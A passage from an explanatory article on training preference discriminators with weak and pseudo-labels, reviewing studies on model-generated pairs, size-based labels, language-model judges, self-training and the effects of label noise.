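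Something similar happened with real text when Askell and colleagues pretrained a discriminator with the preference loss alone. With few task-specific labels, it did better than one without pretraining, but it eventually fell behind. They suspect it had learned trivial features such as length. Simultaneously training it to predict the better text word by word removed the problem.

### Making one answer worse on purpose

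A developer who controls how the texts are made can take the label from the instructions. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Preference Model for LLMs via Automatic Preference Data Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 to write a good and a bad answer to the same request, using opposite phrases to describe them, such as "useful" and "useless" or "correct" and "contains wrong information". When asked to put "The cake was baked by my grandmother" into the active voice, the model gave "My grandmother baked the cake" as its useful answer and repeated the original sentence as its useless one.

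For a second set, Huang and colleagues took a normal answer and had GPT-3.5 damage it one to three times, by deleting useful content, substituting something inappropriate or inserting something irrelevant. Any two versions of the answer then formed a pair, with the earlier one labelled better. For a third set, they paired answers from GPT-3.5 with answers from a much smaller model and always labelled GPT-3.5's answer better.

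An expert reviewed a sample of the pairs:

| How the pair was made | Preferred answer better | About equal | Preferred answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite phrases | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| Step-by-step damage | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Large model over small | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Few labels were backwards, but up to a fifth marked one answer as better when the expert saw no difference. The method also fails on some requests, such as those for a story, where exaggeration and fabrication don't make an answer worse.

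The large-over-small pairs had the most accurate labels but helped the discriminator least. Trained on them alone, it scored 61% on a test of recognising helpful, honest and harmless answers, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 76% when trained on the opposite-phrase pairs alone and 83% when trained on all three sets. Ordinary answers from two models seldom include the dishonest or harmful text that the test covers, so the large-over-small pairs contained too few kinds of difference.

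A discriminator of the same size trained on 161,000 human comparisons scored 81% on this test. The test favours the weak labels, because Huang and colleagues derived their phrases from the same three criteria that it measures. A fairer check is how often each discriminator agreed with people about ordinary answers from two chatbots. For one pair of chatbots, the discriminator trained on weak labels agreed with people 80% of the time and the one trained on human labels 81%. For the other pair, the figures were 79% and 66%.

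Answers that a model writes to be bad can be too easy to spot. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, instead had a model alter the question slightly and answer the altered version as well as it could. If someone asks how to boil an egg, the rejected answer might be a good recipe for poaching one. It reads well but answers the wrong question, so a discriminator cannot rely on clumsy writing to identify it. This approach scored 83.8 on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with an agreed better answer, compared with 80.7 when the model wrote a deliberately bad answer.

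The label is wrong if the second answer suits both questions, or if the model gets the original question wrong. The second error is a real risk here because Wang and colleagues chose 20,582 reasoning questions that they expected to be hard.

Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, to write out its reasoning and then name the better answer. For each pair, the model produced 15 judgements. They kept one that matched the weak label, or dropped the pair if none did. This filter removes a wrongly labelled pair only if all 15 judgements disagree with the label. Otherwise, the model trains on mistaken reasoning.

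After five rounds, the RewardBench score had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. The same procedure with about 10,000 human-labelled pairs in place of the weak ones reached 87.0. But agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. A discriminator can evidently get much better at picking the answer a benchmark counts as correct while agreeing with people only slightly more often.

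Wang and colleagues also mixed weak and human labels in several proportions. Human labels alone scored 85.6 on RewardBench and weak labels alone scored 83.5. The mixtures scored between 83.3 (two weak labels per human label) and 85.8 (five per human label), with no clear trend. These scores show no sign of steady dilution, but RewardBench hardly tracks agreement with people, so it is a poor test for dilution.

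### The larger model wins

The large-over-small rule has since become much more common. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference training can improve a model even when both answers in a pair are worse than the model's own, as long as one is better than the other.

They first showed the effect with bold headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the number of headings in either example. It would presumably also exaggerate an unwanted difference between the preferred and rejected texts.

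In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from two smaller models, the 3-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. They labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as the better one in every pair. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's original data, which used answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0.

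Labels based on size agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of these pairs. Geng and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that GPT-4 itself agrees with people about 65% of the time. If the size rule's disagreements with GPT-4o were unrelated to GPT-4's disagreements with people, the rule would match a person's answer on only about 59% of pairs (0.805 × 0.65 + 0.195 × 0.35). Most of the 11 benchmarks test mathematics, knowledge, coding and the like, so the gains are strong evidence that training on these labels can improve a model's skills but weak evidence that it teaches the model what people prefer.

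Geng and colleagues also proved that training on such pairs can work in logistic regression, where a model is just a list of weights. They measured a model's quality by the cosine $\alpha$ between its weights and the correct ones. Suppose a student of quality $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the answers of a better teacher ($\alpha_c$) to those of a worse one ($\alpha_r$). With enough weights and suitable training settings, the student improves if

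$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\ e_c - e_r \rangle$$

Each $e$ represents a model's errors as the part of its weights, scaled to length one, that points away from the correct ones. The left side grows with the gap in quality between the teachers. The right side measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's own errors. Unrelated errors barely overlap in a model with many weights, so even a small gap is usually enough for training to help. But if the student and the better teacher share a fault that the worse teacher lacks, the right side grows and training can make the student worse.

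In practice, the gap in quality between the two models has to be fairly large. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Benchmark scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training a model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse. DPO made both answers less likely in these cases, and they suspect that this did harm because even the rejected answers were much better than the trained model's own.

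The Allen Institute for AI used the method to train its open reasoning models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers labelled the answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as better than the answer from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Training their own model to imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse, but training it on the pairs mostly helped. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on a mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding test. Its scores on two tests of following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6 and from 37.0 to 34.4, but a later stage of reinforcement learning more than made up for the loss. For the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers combined size-based pairs with pairs labelled by a language model and found that both kinds helped.

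*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy fell at first when it was trained on the same kind of Olmo pairs. The model sends each token through only some of its parts, and DPO worked once the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread the tokens evenly among those parts, so the labels probably didn't cause the drop.

### What else differs between a large and a small model?

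Two models differ in habits as well as quality, and the size rule labels the larger model's habits as better in every pair. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how easily a discriminator could exploit this. Suppose the larger model shows some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. If the models write independently, someone who looks only at that feature can predict the label with accuracy

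$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. More data from the same two models does not lower this figure. The average can also hide stronger patterns, for example when the larger model uses more bullet points for mathematics and fewer for code.

Curci and colleagues found such differences. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with the 0.6-billion version. In a comparison dataset with answers from many models and labels from a language model, the preferred answer was longer only 55% of the time. Pairs from the older Olmo 2 family had almost no length difference, but their formatting still differed. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only features such as bold type and hash signs could tell the two models'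 answers apart well for an Olmo 2 pair and perfectly for another pair of models.

The training results were correspondingly poor. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points on four benchmarks from the many-model dataset but lost 0.1 from pairs written by only two models. Curci and colleagues then drew answers from nine models, grouped into three tiers by benchmark scores, and always labelled the higher-tier answer as preferred. The average gain rose from 0.55 points with the two-model pairs to 1.45 for one trained model, and from 0.82 to 2.00 for another. A third model improved slightly and a fourth did not. All four did much worse than they had with the original many-model dataset.

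These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched judge-labelled data with two different starting models. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different trained models, and Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best pairs, the benchmark average hardly changed (62.9 against 63.4), which suggests that the choice of models to write the texts matters more than who labels them. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences directly, so their explanation remains plausible but unproven.

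### A language model as the judge

A language model can also read both texts in each pair and choose between them using criteria the developer has written. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a list of principles as these criteria. Unlike a rule about authorship or size, the model can choose text from either source.

According to Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels for the original version of their dataset cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or roughly 4 cents per prompt, while a human comparison costs a few dollars.

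Published rates of agreement between model judges and people vary widely, largely because the tests differ. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 87% of pairs from one set of chatbots and 92% from another. Those figures exclude ties, which removes many of the hardest pairs. In the second test, GPT-4 also judged its own answers, so a bias towards them would have raised its agreement whenever people preferred them too. Wang and colleagues report 79.1% for a 2024 version of GPT-4 on MT-Bench, again without ties, and Geng and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of 65%. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable, but the spread shows that an agreement rate means little unless we know which pairs the test included.

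A model that judges pairs of texts can change its verdict when the two texts swap places. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the original Llama 3 70B picked the better answer 65.5% of the time on average, but only 56.5% of the time in both orders. When the verdict flips, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as half correct in the average. The nine-point gap therefore means that the verdict flipped on about 18% of pairs. After five rounds of training, average accuracy was 71.0% and accuracy in both orders was 60.6%, which implies flips on about 21% of pairs, so the model had not become more consistent.

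Some of those flips probably had nothing to do with position, since the model sampled its reasoning at random each time. It also had no strong overall bias towards either position, since it was about equally accurate whether the better answer came first or second. Errors like these are close to random if the developer shuffles the order of the texts. The developer can remove many of them by asking in both orders and dropping the pairs on which the verdict changes.

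Shuffling the answers doesn't correct a judge's bias towards certain kinds of text. Curci and colleagues list length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own writing as known influences on judges' choices. The last can arise when a company's model labels a set of answers that includes some from related models. A judge biased towards its own style will favour those answers in either order, and repeating the comparison will usually produce the same label.

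Such a bias is hard to notice if another language model also grades the finished generator. After preference training, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares chatbot answers. The developers used a version of the test that corrects for length, but not for every other feature that a model might rate more highly than people do. Measuring how much of such a gain people would notice requires new human comparisons.

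## How does a discriminator trained on few labels label more data?

Developers can train a new discriminator on the pseudo-labels an earlier one produced, and repeat the process. This is called bootstrapping or, in most of the machine-learning literature, self-training.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, describe a simple version:

1. Train a discriminator on the human-labelled pairs.
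2. Use it to predict the better text in every unlabelled pair, and record each prediction as a label.
3. Keep only the pairs where the discriminator gives its own answer a probability of at least 80%.
4. Add these to the human-labelled pairs and train the discriminator further on the combined set.
5. Return to step 2 with the new discriminator.

Each round relabels the whole pool, so a pseudo-label from the first round can change or disappear in the second.

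To test this, He and colleagues took about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. Llama 3 8B, trained on the remaining 43,750 labelled pairs, scored 68.8 on RewardBench. Three rounds of bootstrapping raised the score to 79.0, 82.8 and 84.2. Training on every label gave 86.2, so bootstrapping closed 88% of the gap. The smaller Gemma 2B started with four times as many labels and closed 76% of its gap, with almost no progress in the third round. These gains are large, but 43,750 labels is not a small number even though it is a small share of the data, and some of the labels came from language models.

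### What can a discriminator learn from its own answers?

Pseudo-labels contain no new information about what people prefer. Suppose the discriminator gives summary B an 80% chance of winning. If the developer recorded this as an 80–20 split, training on it would change nothing, because the pushes for and against B would cancel. Recording B as the outright winner instead raises B's score further, which strengthens the prediction the discriminator had already made.

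The new pairs do contain information about texts. Suppose the discriminator has learned from the human labels that summaries with wrong facts lose. It will score such summaries lower in the new pairs, and they may also tend to be vague about names and places. Training on these pseudo-labels links vagueness with losing, so the discriminator can then detect a poor summary that has no wrong facts. But it will also form links with anything else that accompanies its confident labels, such as length.

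Keeping only the labels a discriminator is confident about helps if its confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. A discriminator is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If it is calibrated, keeping only labels with confidence above 80% holds the share of wrong labels below 20%. He et al. compared Gemma's predictions with the hidden labels and found that it was underconfident at first but close to calibrated after three rounds.

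Bootstrapping can also train the discriminator on more relevant texts. Human comparisons often involve the output of older models, and discriminators judge unfamiliar texts poorly. Pseudo-labelled pairs can instead come from the current generator, whose texts the discriminator will have to score.

The main danger is self-confirmation, in which a discriminator trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. Good average calibration doesn't prevent this, because the errors may be concentrated in one class of texts. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' discriminator undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. If it labelled such pairs, it would choose the longer summary in 37% of them, while human labellers chose it in 24%. The next discriminator would favour length more strongly and become more confident about long texts, so more of these labels would pass the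 filter.

Plain "A" or "B" labels also erase disagreement. Even if the discriminator correctly predicts that people split 80–20 on a certain kind of pair, it labels every such pair with the majority's choice, so the minority's view disappears from the pseudo-labelled data.

The RewardBench results suggest a persistent bias. Simpler answers tend to be correct on the benchmark's difficult chat questions, according to He and colleagues. Gemma scored 36.0% on these questions after its initial training and 35.7% after three rounds, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on all the labels gave only 37.5%, so bootstrapping did not cause the problem, though it did not correct it. PairRM, an existing small discriminator that received only pseudo-labels, fell from 53.3% to 43.0% on the same questions. Its overall average rose from 58.0 to 70.1, mostly because it improved greatly on safety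 questions.

### Pairing the best text with the worst

Two random texts from one generator are often similar in quality, which makes them hard to label. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, sampled 64 texts for each prompt and kept only the two that their discriminator ranked best and worst, as a pair.

They proved that such labels are usually right if the discriminator is accurate enough. Suppose that its estimate of the probability that people prefer one text to another is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, and that some pair of possible texts has a certain winner. The discriminator must give that winner a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. With enough samples, the pair it selects gets at least as high a probability, so the true probability that people agree with its label is at least

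$$1 - 2\varepsilon$$

If the discriminator is never off by more than ten percentage points, at least 80% of these labels are right. That condition is hard to meet because choosing the highest-scoring of 64 texts (best-of-n selection) tends to find texts that the discriminator overrates. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no decline with up to 64 samples.

The main test, on Reddit summaries, used half of the human comparisons, about 32,000, and added pseudo-labelled pairs in equal proportion. The table shows how often each discriminator agreed with held-out human labels. It also shows how often the summary that the discriminator chose as the best of 64 beat a single summary from the same generator. A separate model, trained on other human comparisons, judged which summary was better.

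| Training data | Agreement with people | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best-against-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best-against-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs with no filter made the discriminator slightly worse. Pace and colleagues found that pairing the best text with the worst helped about as much as using the other half of the human labels, or more.

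Part of that gain may come from the discriminator that supplied the labels. It took both summaries as input together, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them separately, and it already agreed with people 72.5% of the time. The final discriminator, which scored summaries separately, only matched that rate. Bootstrapping may therefore have trained a more convenient type of discriminator to reproduce the labels of a better type.

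Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure after reinforcement learning, using texts from the updated generator. The discriminator lost some of its gain in agreement with people, but the summaries it selected won more contests. The researchers attribute this difference to the test comparisons being old and involving texts unlike those the generator now writes. That is plausible, but because models judged the contests, a drift away from human preferences could produce the same pattern.

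Keeping only the most confident best-against-worst pairs helped further, although Stiennon and colleagues had gained nothing by dropping their annotators' least confident labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that a person's low-confidence label is still better evidence of what people prefer than a discriminator's. They also point out that discarding pairs matters less when new ones are easy to generate.

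### Weighting labels by confidence

A threshold of 80% discards a label with 79% confidence and treats one with 81% like a human answer. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, kept every pair and multiplied its loss by

$$w = 2p - 1$$

where $p$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to its chosen label. The weight is 0 at 50% confidence, 0.6 at 80% and 0.9 at 95%. If the discriminator is calibrated, $w$ is the share of such labels that are right minus the share that are wrong, so it reflects how much they help on balance.

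Afzali and colleagues used discriminators with 125 million or 500 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After training on 30% of a dataset's human labels, the discriminators matched the human answer on only 63% to 69% of the remaining pairs. The researchers then used DPO to train a larger model on these weighted pseudo-labels and compared it with the same model trained on all the human labels, in eight combinations of model and dataset.

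Pseudo-labels gave the higher score in seven cases. The largest gain was for Qwen 7B on helpfulness, from 58.5 to 70.8. Pseudo-labels lowered OPT 1.3B's score on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data from 71.9 to 69.9. In another test, a discriminator trained on 20% of the human labels (about 34,000 comparisons) led to a score of 70.3, compared with 69.7 for all the human labels.

Surprisingly, labels that contradict people a third of the time could work better than people's own. This is possibly because a discriminator averages over thousands of annotators' answers, so its confident predictions may match the majority better than a single person's choice. But no person judged the final models. The score is the share of prompts on which a reward model rated the trained model's answer above the answer from before preference training. For the helpfulness and harmlessness data, this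 reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which could favour some of the same surface features as the small discriminators. Each result also comes from a single run.

Weighting pairs did better than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of them in all six comparisons. The best cut-off differed between datasets, so a developer would have had to search for it. Using $p$ itself as the weight, which gives a pair with $p = 0.5$ half the influence of a pair with $p = 1$, lowered the average score from 72.7 to 69.4. This drop is better evidence for the formula than the comparison with an older, unweighted method, whose discriminator agreed with people on only 52% to 57% of pairs.

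### Letting the generator judge itself

After DPO training, a generator can serve as its own discriminator. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this in *Spread Preference Annotation* to label more data without a separate model.

Kim and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset. The model then wrote two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts. In each pair, they labelled as better the answer whose probability had risen more since preference training began. They trained the model on these pairs, then repeated the process with 20,000 and then 30,000 prompts. For the 10% of pairs with the least certain labels, they gave the opposite label a tenth of the weight.

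The table shows how often each model beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, before and after correcting for answer length. Zephyr is a chatbot built on the same base model and trained on all of UltraFeedback.

| Model | Labelled pairs | Win rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Bootstrapping | 2,000 | 21.1% | 15.4% |
| Zephyr | About 60,000 | 10.0% | 11.8% |

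Bootstrapping beat Zephyr with a thirtieth of the labels. The special treatment of uncertain pairs contributed little, since the win rate was already 19.9% without it. But Zephyr learned from a fixed set of other models' answers, while the bootstrapped model kept learning from its own recent ones, so the advantage may come as much from the answers used for training as from the labels.

Longer answers explain part of the gain. The lead over ordinary DPO was 13.4 percentage points before correcting for length and 6.4 afterwards. With Llama 3 8B, bootstrapping raised the win rate by 9.5 points but the length-corrected win rate by only 0.9, so most of the apparent improvement came with longer answers.

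Kim and colleagues call their 2,000 starting labels human, but the labels come from UltraFeedback, where Pace and colleagues state that GPT-4 rated the answers. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that a few labels from one model can train a generator to write answers that a similar model rates highly. It does not directly test whether the method preserves human preferences.

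### Labelling single texts

Developers often have many more single answers than labelled pairs. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, label each answer as good or bad by comparing its score with a threshold. The score is the average log-probability the generator gives to the answer's tokens. From the labelled pairs, they estimate how the scores of preferred and rejected answers are distributed, then place the threshold where it would misclassify the fewest answers. They keep recalculating the threshold as training separates the two groups.

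Training begins with the labelled pairs alone and gradually gives more weight to the pseudo-labels. The smallest UltraFeedback test used 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single answers from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The weight on the labelled pairs could eventually fall to their share of the data, just under 3%.

With Mistral 7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 26.7%, compared with 17.0% for DPO and 18.2% for Kim and colleagues' method on the same 611 pairs. With Llama 3 8B, it was only 14.8%, about the same as with He and colleagues' method (14.9%). These labels also came from GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results.

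Some of Mistral's improvement may come from imitating the extra answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, their model answers a question about sewing on a button with a list of materials and numbered steps, much like an answer in UltraChat. Learning this format is useful, but the model didn't necessarily learn it from the preferences in the 611 pairs.

A toy experiment by Lee and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They trained GPT-2 to prefer short words, using ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled examples. Their method reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for DPO. When they reversed half of the ten labels, which left no overall preference to learn, accuracy was still 76%. The labels cannot explain this result, so the model or the training method probably favoured short words already. With 100 labelled pairs, half of them reversed, accuracy fell to 56%.

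*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses another difficulty with scoring single texts, in discriminators for individual people. Comparisons fix only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but the first prompt's rejected answer scores far above the second prompt's preferred one. Any single threshold would therefore mislabel at least one of the four answers.

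Xu and colleagues add a penalty that draws the average of each labelled pair's scores towards zero:

$$\text{penalty} = \left(\frac{s_w + s_l}{2}\right)^2$$

In the example, both pairs would move to 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero would classify every answer correctly. Xu and colleagues then estimate, for each person, the probability that the person prefers a text with a given score. They label texts with a high probability as good and those with a low probability as bad, and ignore the rest. The same text can therefore be labelled good for one person and bad for another.

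The penalty determined whether bootstrapping helped or harmed. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons from people whose labels were in the training set:

| Dataset | Original labels only | With pseudo-labels, no penalty | With pseudo-labels and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, moderate differences in taste | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer2, sharp differences in taste | 65.4% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
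| Reddit, 100 labels per person | 69.5% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit, 150 labels per person | 69.0% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

Without pseudo-labels, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The losses in the middle column are direct evidence that pseudo-labels can dilute a preference, at least when they come from scores that aren't comparable. The Reddit data come from 20 real annotators. For HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues simulated people by giving different weights to human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

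On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, 25 labels from each of 19 people gave an accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 81.3% for the best alternative. But these discriminators used the internal representations of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was already 80.3% accurate without any personal labels. Each person's labels only had to determine the relative weight of two scoring patterns shared by everyone, which helps explain how 25 could be enough.

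Pseudo-labels also helped more when the unlabelled texts came from the same generators as the labelled ones. In a simulated test with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, they raised accuracy by 3.2 points in that case, but by only 0.7 points when the unlabelled texts came from two other generators.

### Keeping pseudo-labels out of the discriminator

Self-confirmation happens only when a discriminator learns from its own labels. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training the discriminator only on trusted labels and using its pseudo-labels only to train the generator. As the generator changes, *D2PO* collects trusted labels for some of the generator's new texts and uses them to update the discriminator.

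Singhal and colleagues present trusted labels as a stand-in for human feedback, but the labels they used came from programmed rules, GPT-4 or another reward model. In one task, the generator had to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a short text. They started with 1,600 trusted labels and added as many as 4,000 more during training, along with 64,000 pseudo-labels. After 100 of the new trusted labels, the generator did as well as one trained on 300 without pseudo-labels. On an arithmetic task, pseudo-labels did not clearly reduce the number of trusted labels needed.

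A discriminator trained once on 50,000 labels became much less accurate as the generator's texts changed, and at times did no better than chance. Updating the discriminator regularly largely prevented this and used far fewer labels.

Singhal and colleagues also let the generator judge its own texts, which meant that training on pseudo-labels changed the judge too. Training failed on two of four synthetic tasks and went poorly on a third, and they suspect that noisy labels had contaminated the judge. Self-judging did best on the fourth task, where the true reward was a difference between two models' log-probabilities. A DPO score has a similar form, so the generator may have been unusually well suited to judging that task.

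The pairs given a trusted label were usually those with the smallest gap between the discriminator's scores, and the discriminator labelled the clearer cases. Choosing pairs at random generally worked about as well.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project (2025) combined human checking with machine labels on a much larger scale. People verified labels for a starting set of pairs, which language models then used as guidance when labelling and filtering more data. The team trained eight discriminators on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People could check only a small fraction of these directly, so the result depends heavily on how well the verified examples represent the rest. Xu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version on individual people's choices and found that it correctly predicted 80.3% of them on Chatbot Arena but only 64.5% on Reddit summaries.

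### When the majority is wrong

Another way to get more reliable pseudo-labels is to ask the model repeatedly and take the most common answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this, mainly in mathematics, in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. A model solves each problem 32 times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. The model then trains to prefer its solutions that reach this answer over those that don't.

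Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability $\rho$. Wang and colleagues show that the chance of a majority among $m$ attempts differing from the answer the model usually gives is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

Taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the result more likely to match the model's usual answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, a majority of 33 attempts is right at least 93% of the time, and a majority of 65 at least 99%. If it is right only 30% of the time, those are the chances that the majority is wrong.

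The results for a standard majority-vote method on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, fit this account:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.5% | Training collapsed |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The models that were more accurate at the start improved, and the others got worse. The starting accuracy needed for improvement varied between problem sets. On AMC competition problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B improved from 22.0% to 33.6%. Those problems have many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the model's most common one even if the model rarely gives it.

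Wang and colleagues developed a method that updates more cautiously when the votes are divided. It matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 tests, and raised Qwen2.5 1.5B to 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro questions. It cannot detect errors that the votes agree on, which they note is generally impossible without outside information.

The two-answer formula applies directly to comparisons, because all wrong votes go to the same answer. Repeated judgements can correct random errors, such as verdicts that change from one reading to the next. But if a discriminator usually prefers a padded summary where people would choose a concise one, more votes will make the wrong label more consistent. Consistent votes are taken as a sign of confidence, so the wrong label is likely to pass a threshold or receive a high weight. In mathematics, an answer key can later expose the mistake, but finding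 a wrong preference label requires asking people about the same kinds of summaries.

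## What do wrong labels do to a learned preference?

Random errors weaken a learned preference but rarely reverse it. Systematic errors can reverse it, and adding more labels of the same kind makes the reversal stronger. Short calculations show both effects, using simple models that treat one kind of comparison at a time and mostly assume that the discriminator exactly reproduces the percentages in its training labels.

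### Random flips shrink the gap in scores

Suppose 80% of people prefer summary B to summary A, and 30% of labels come out reversed, whatever the summaries are like. A label favours B if the person would have chosen B and the label is right (0.8 × 0.7 = 56%), or if the person would have chosen A and the label is wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 6%). So 62% of labels favour B. For a true preference $p$ and a noise rate $e$, the share of labels that favour B is

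$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the gap in scores that best fits the noisy labels, which is $\ln(q/(1-q))$. With accurate labels, it would be $\ln(p/(1-p))$. In the example, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.49. B still scores higher, as it would at any noise rate below 50%. At 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% the order reverses.

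With $\beta = 1$, the smaller gap makes the ideal generator write B only $\exp(0.49/\beta) = 1.6$ times as often as A, instead of four times. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.353 restores the ratio of four. The table shows what the same change does to other pairs, assuming the starting model was equally likely to write either text.

| People who prefer B | Labels that favour B | Bs per A: accurate labels, β = 1 | Bs per A: noisy labels, β = 1 | Bs per A: noisy labels, β = 0.353 |
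|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 62% | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 99% | 70% | 99 | 2.3 | 10.4 |

A smaller $\beta$ makes up for only part of the loss because random flips shrink strong preferences the most. Even if everyone prefers B, a 30% noise rate limits the gap to $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. After the adjustment, if 99% of people prefer one text to another, the generator still writes the rejected text about once for every ten times it writes the preferred one.

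If the developer knows the noise rate, the true gap can be calculated from the learned one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give the formula

$$\text{true gap} = \ln \frac{\exp(g) - a}{1 - a\exp(g)}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

where $g$ is the learned gap. Putting in 0.49 and a noise rate of 30% gives 1.39 again. The noise rate is hard to find from the labels alone, however. Wang and colleagues assume that people agree completely about which text is better and that all disagreement in the data is noise. In a test with a single pair, an ordinary discriminator settled on a preference of 80% when they reversed 20% of the labels. Accurate labels from people who split 80–20 would have produced exactly the same result.

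Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so random flips should harm it less than they harm a generator trained with a fixed $\beta$. Wang and colleagues compared the two for another purpose. They reversed 20% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and a summary dataset, and had GPT-5 judge the results against the starting model's answers. With Llama 3.2 3B, the win rate fell by 1.7 points on dialogue and 3.0 on summaries for best-of-20, and by 5.0 and 7.6 for DPO. With the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, best-of-20 lost less than DPO on summaries (5.1 points against 8.5) but slightly more on dialogue (7.9 against 7.2). Wrong labels still harm best-of-n partly because a real dataset is finite, so they also make the learned order less reliable.

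### How many human labels is a weak label worth?

If each vote for B counts as +1 and each vote for A as −1, the average human vote is a small number $m$ when people are almost evenly divided, and each vote varies around it by about 1. If the weak labels' errors are random, the average weak vote is $sm$, where $s = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$ (here $s$ is not a score). Labels with 60% accuracy have $s = 0.2$, so their average vote has the same sign as the average human vote but is only a fifth as large.

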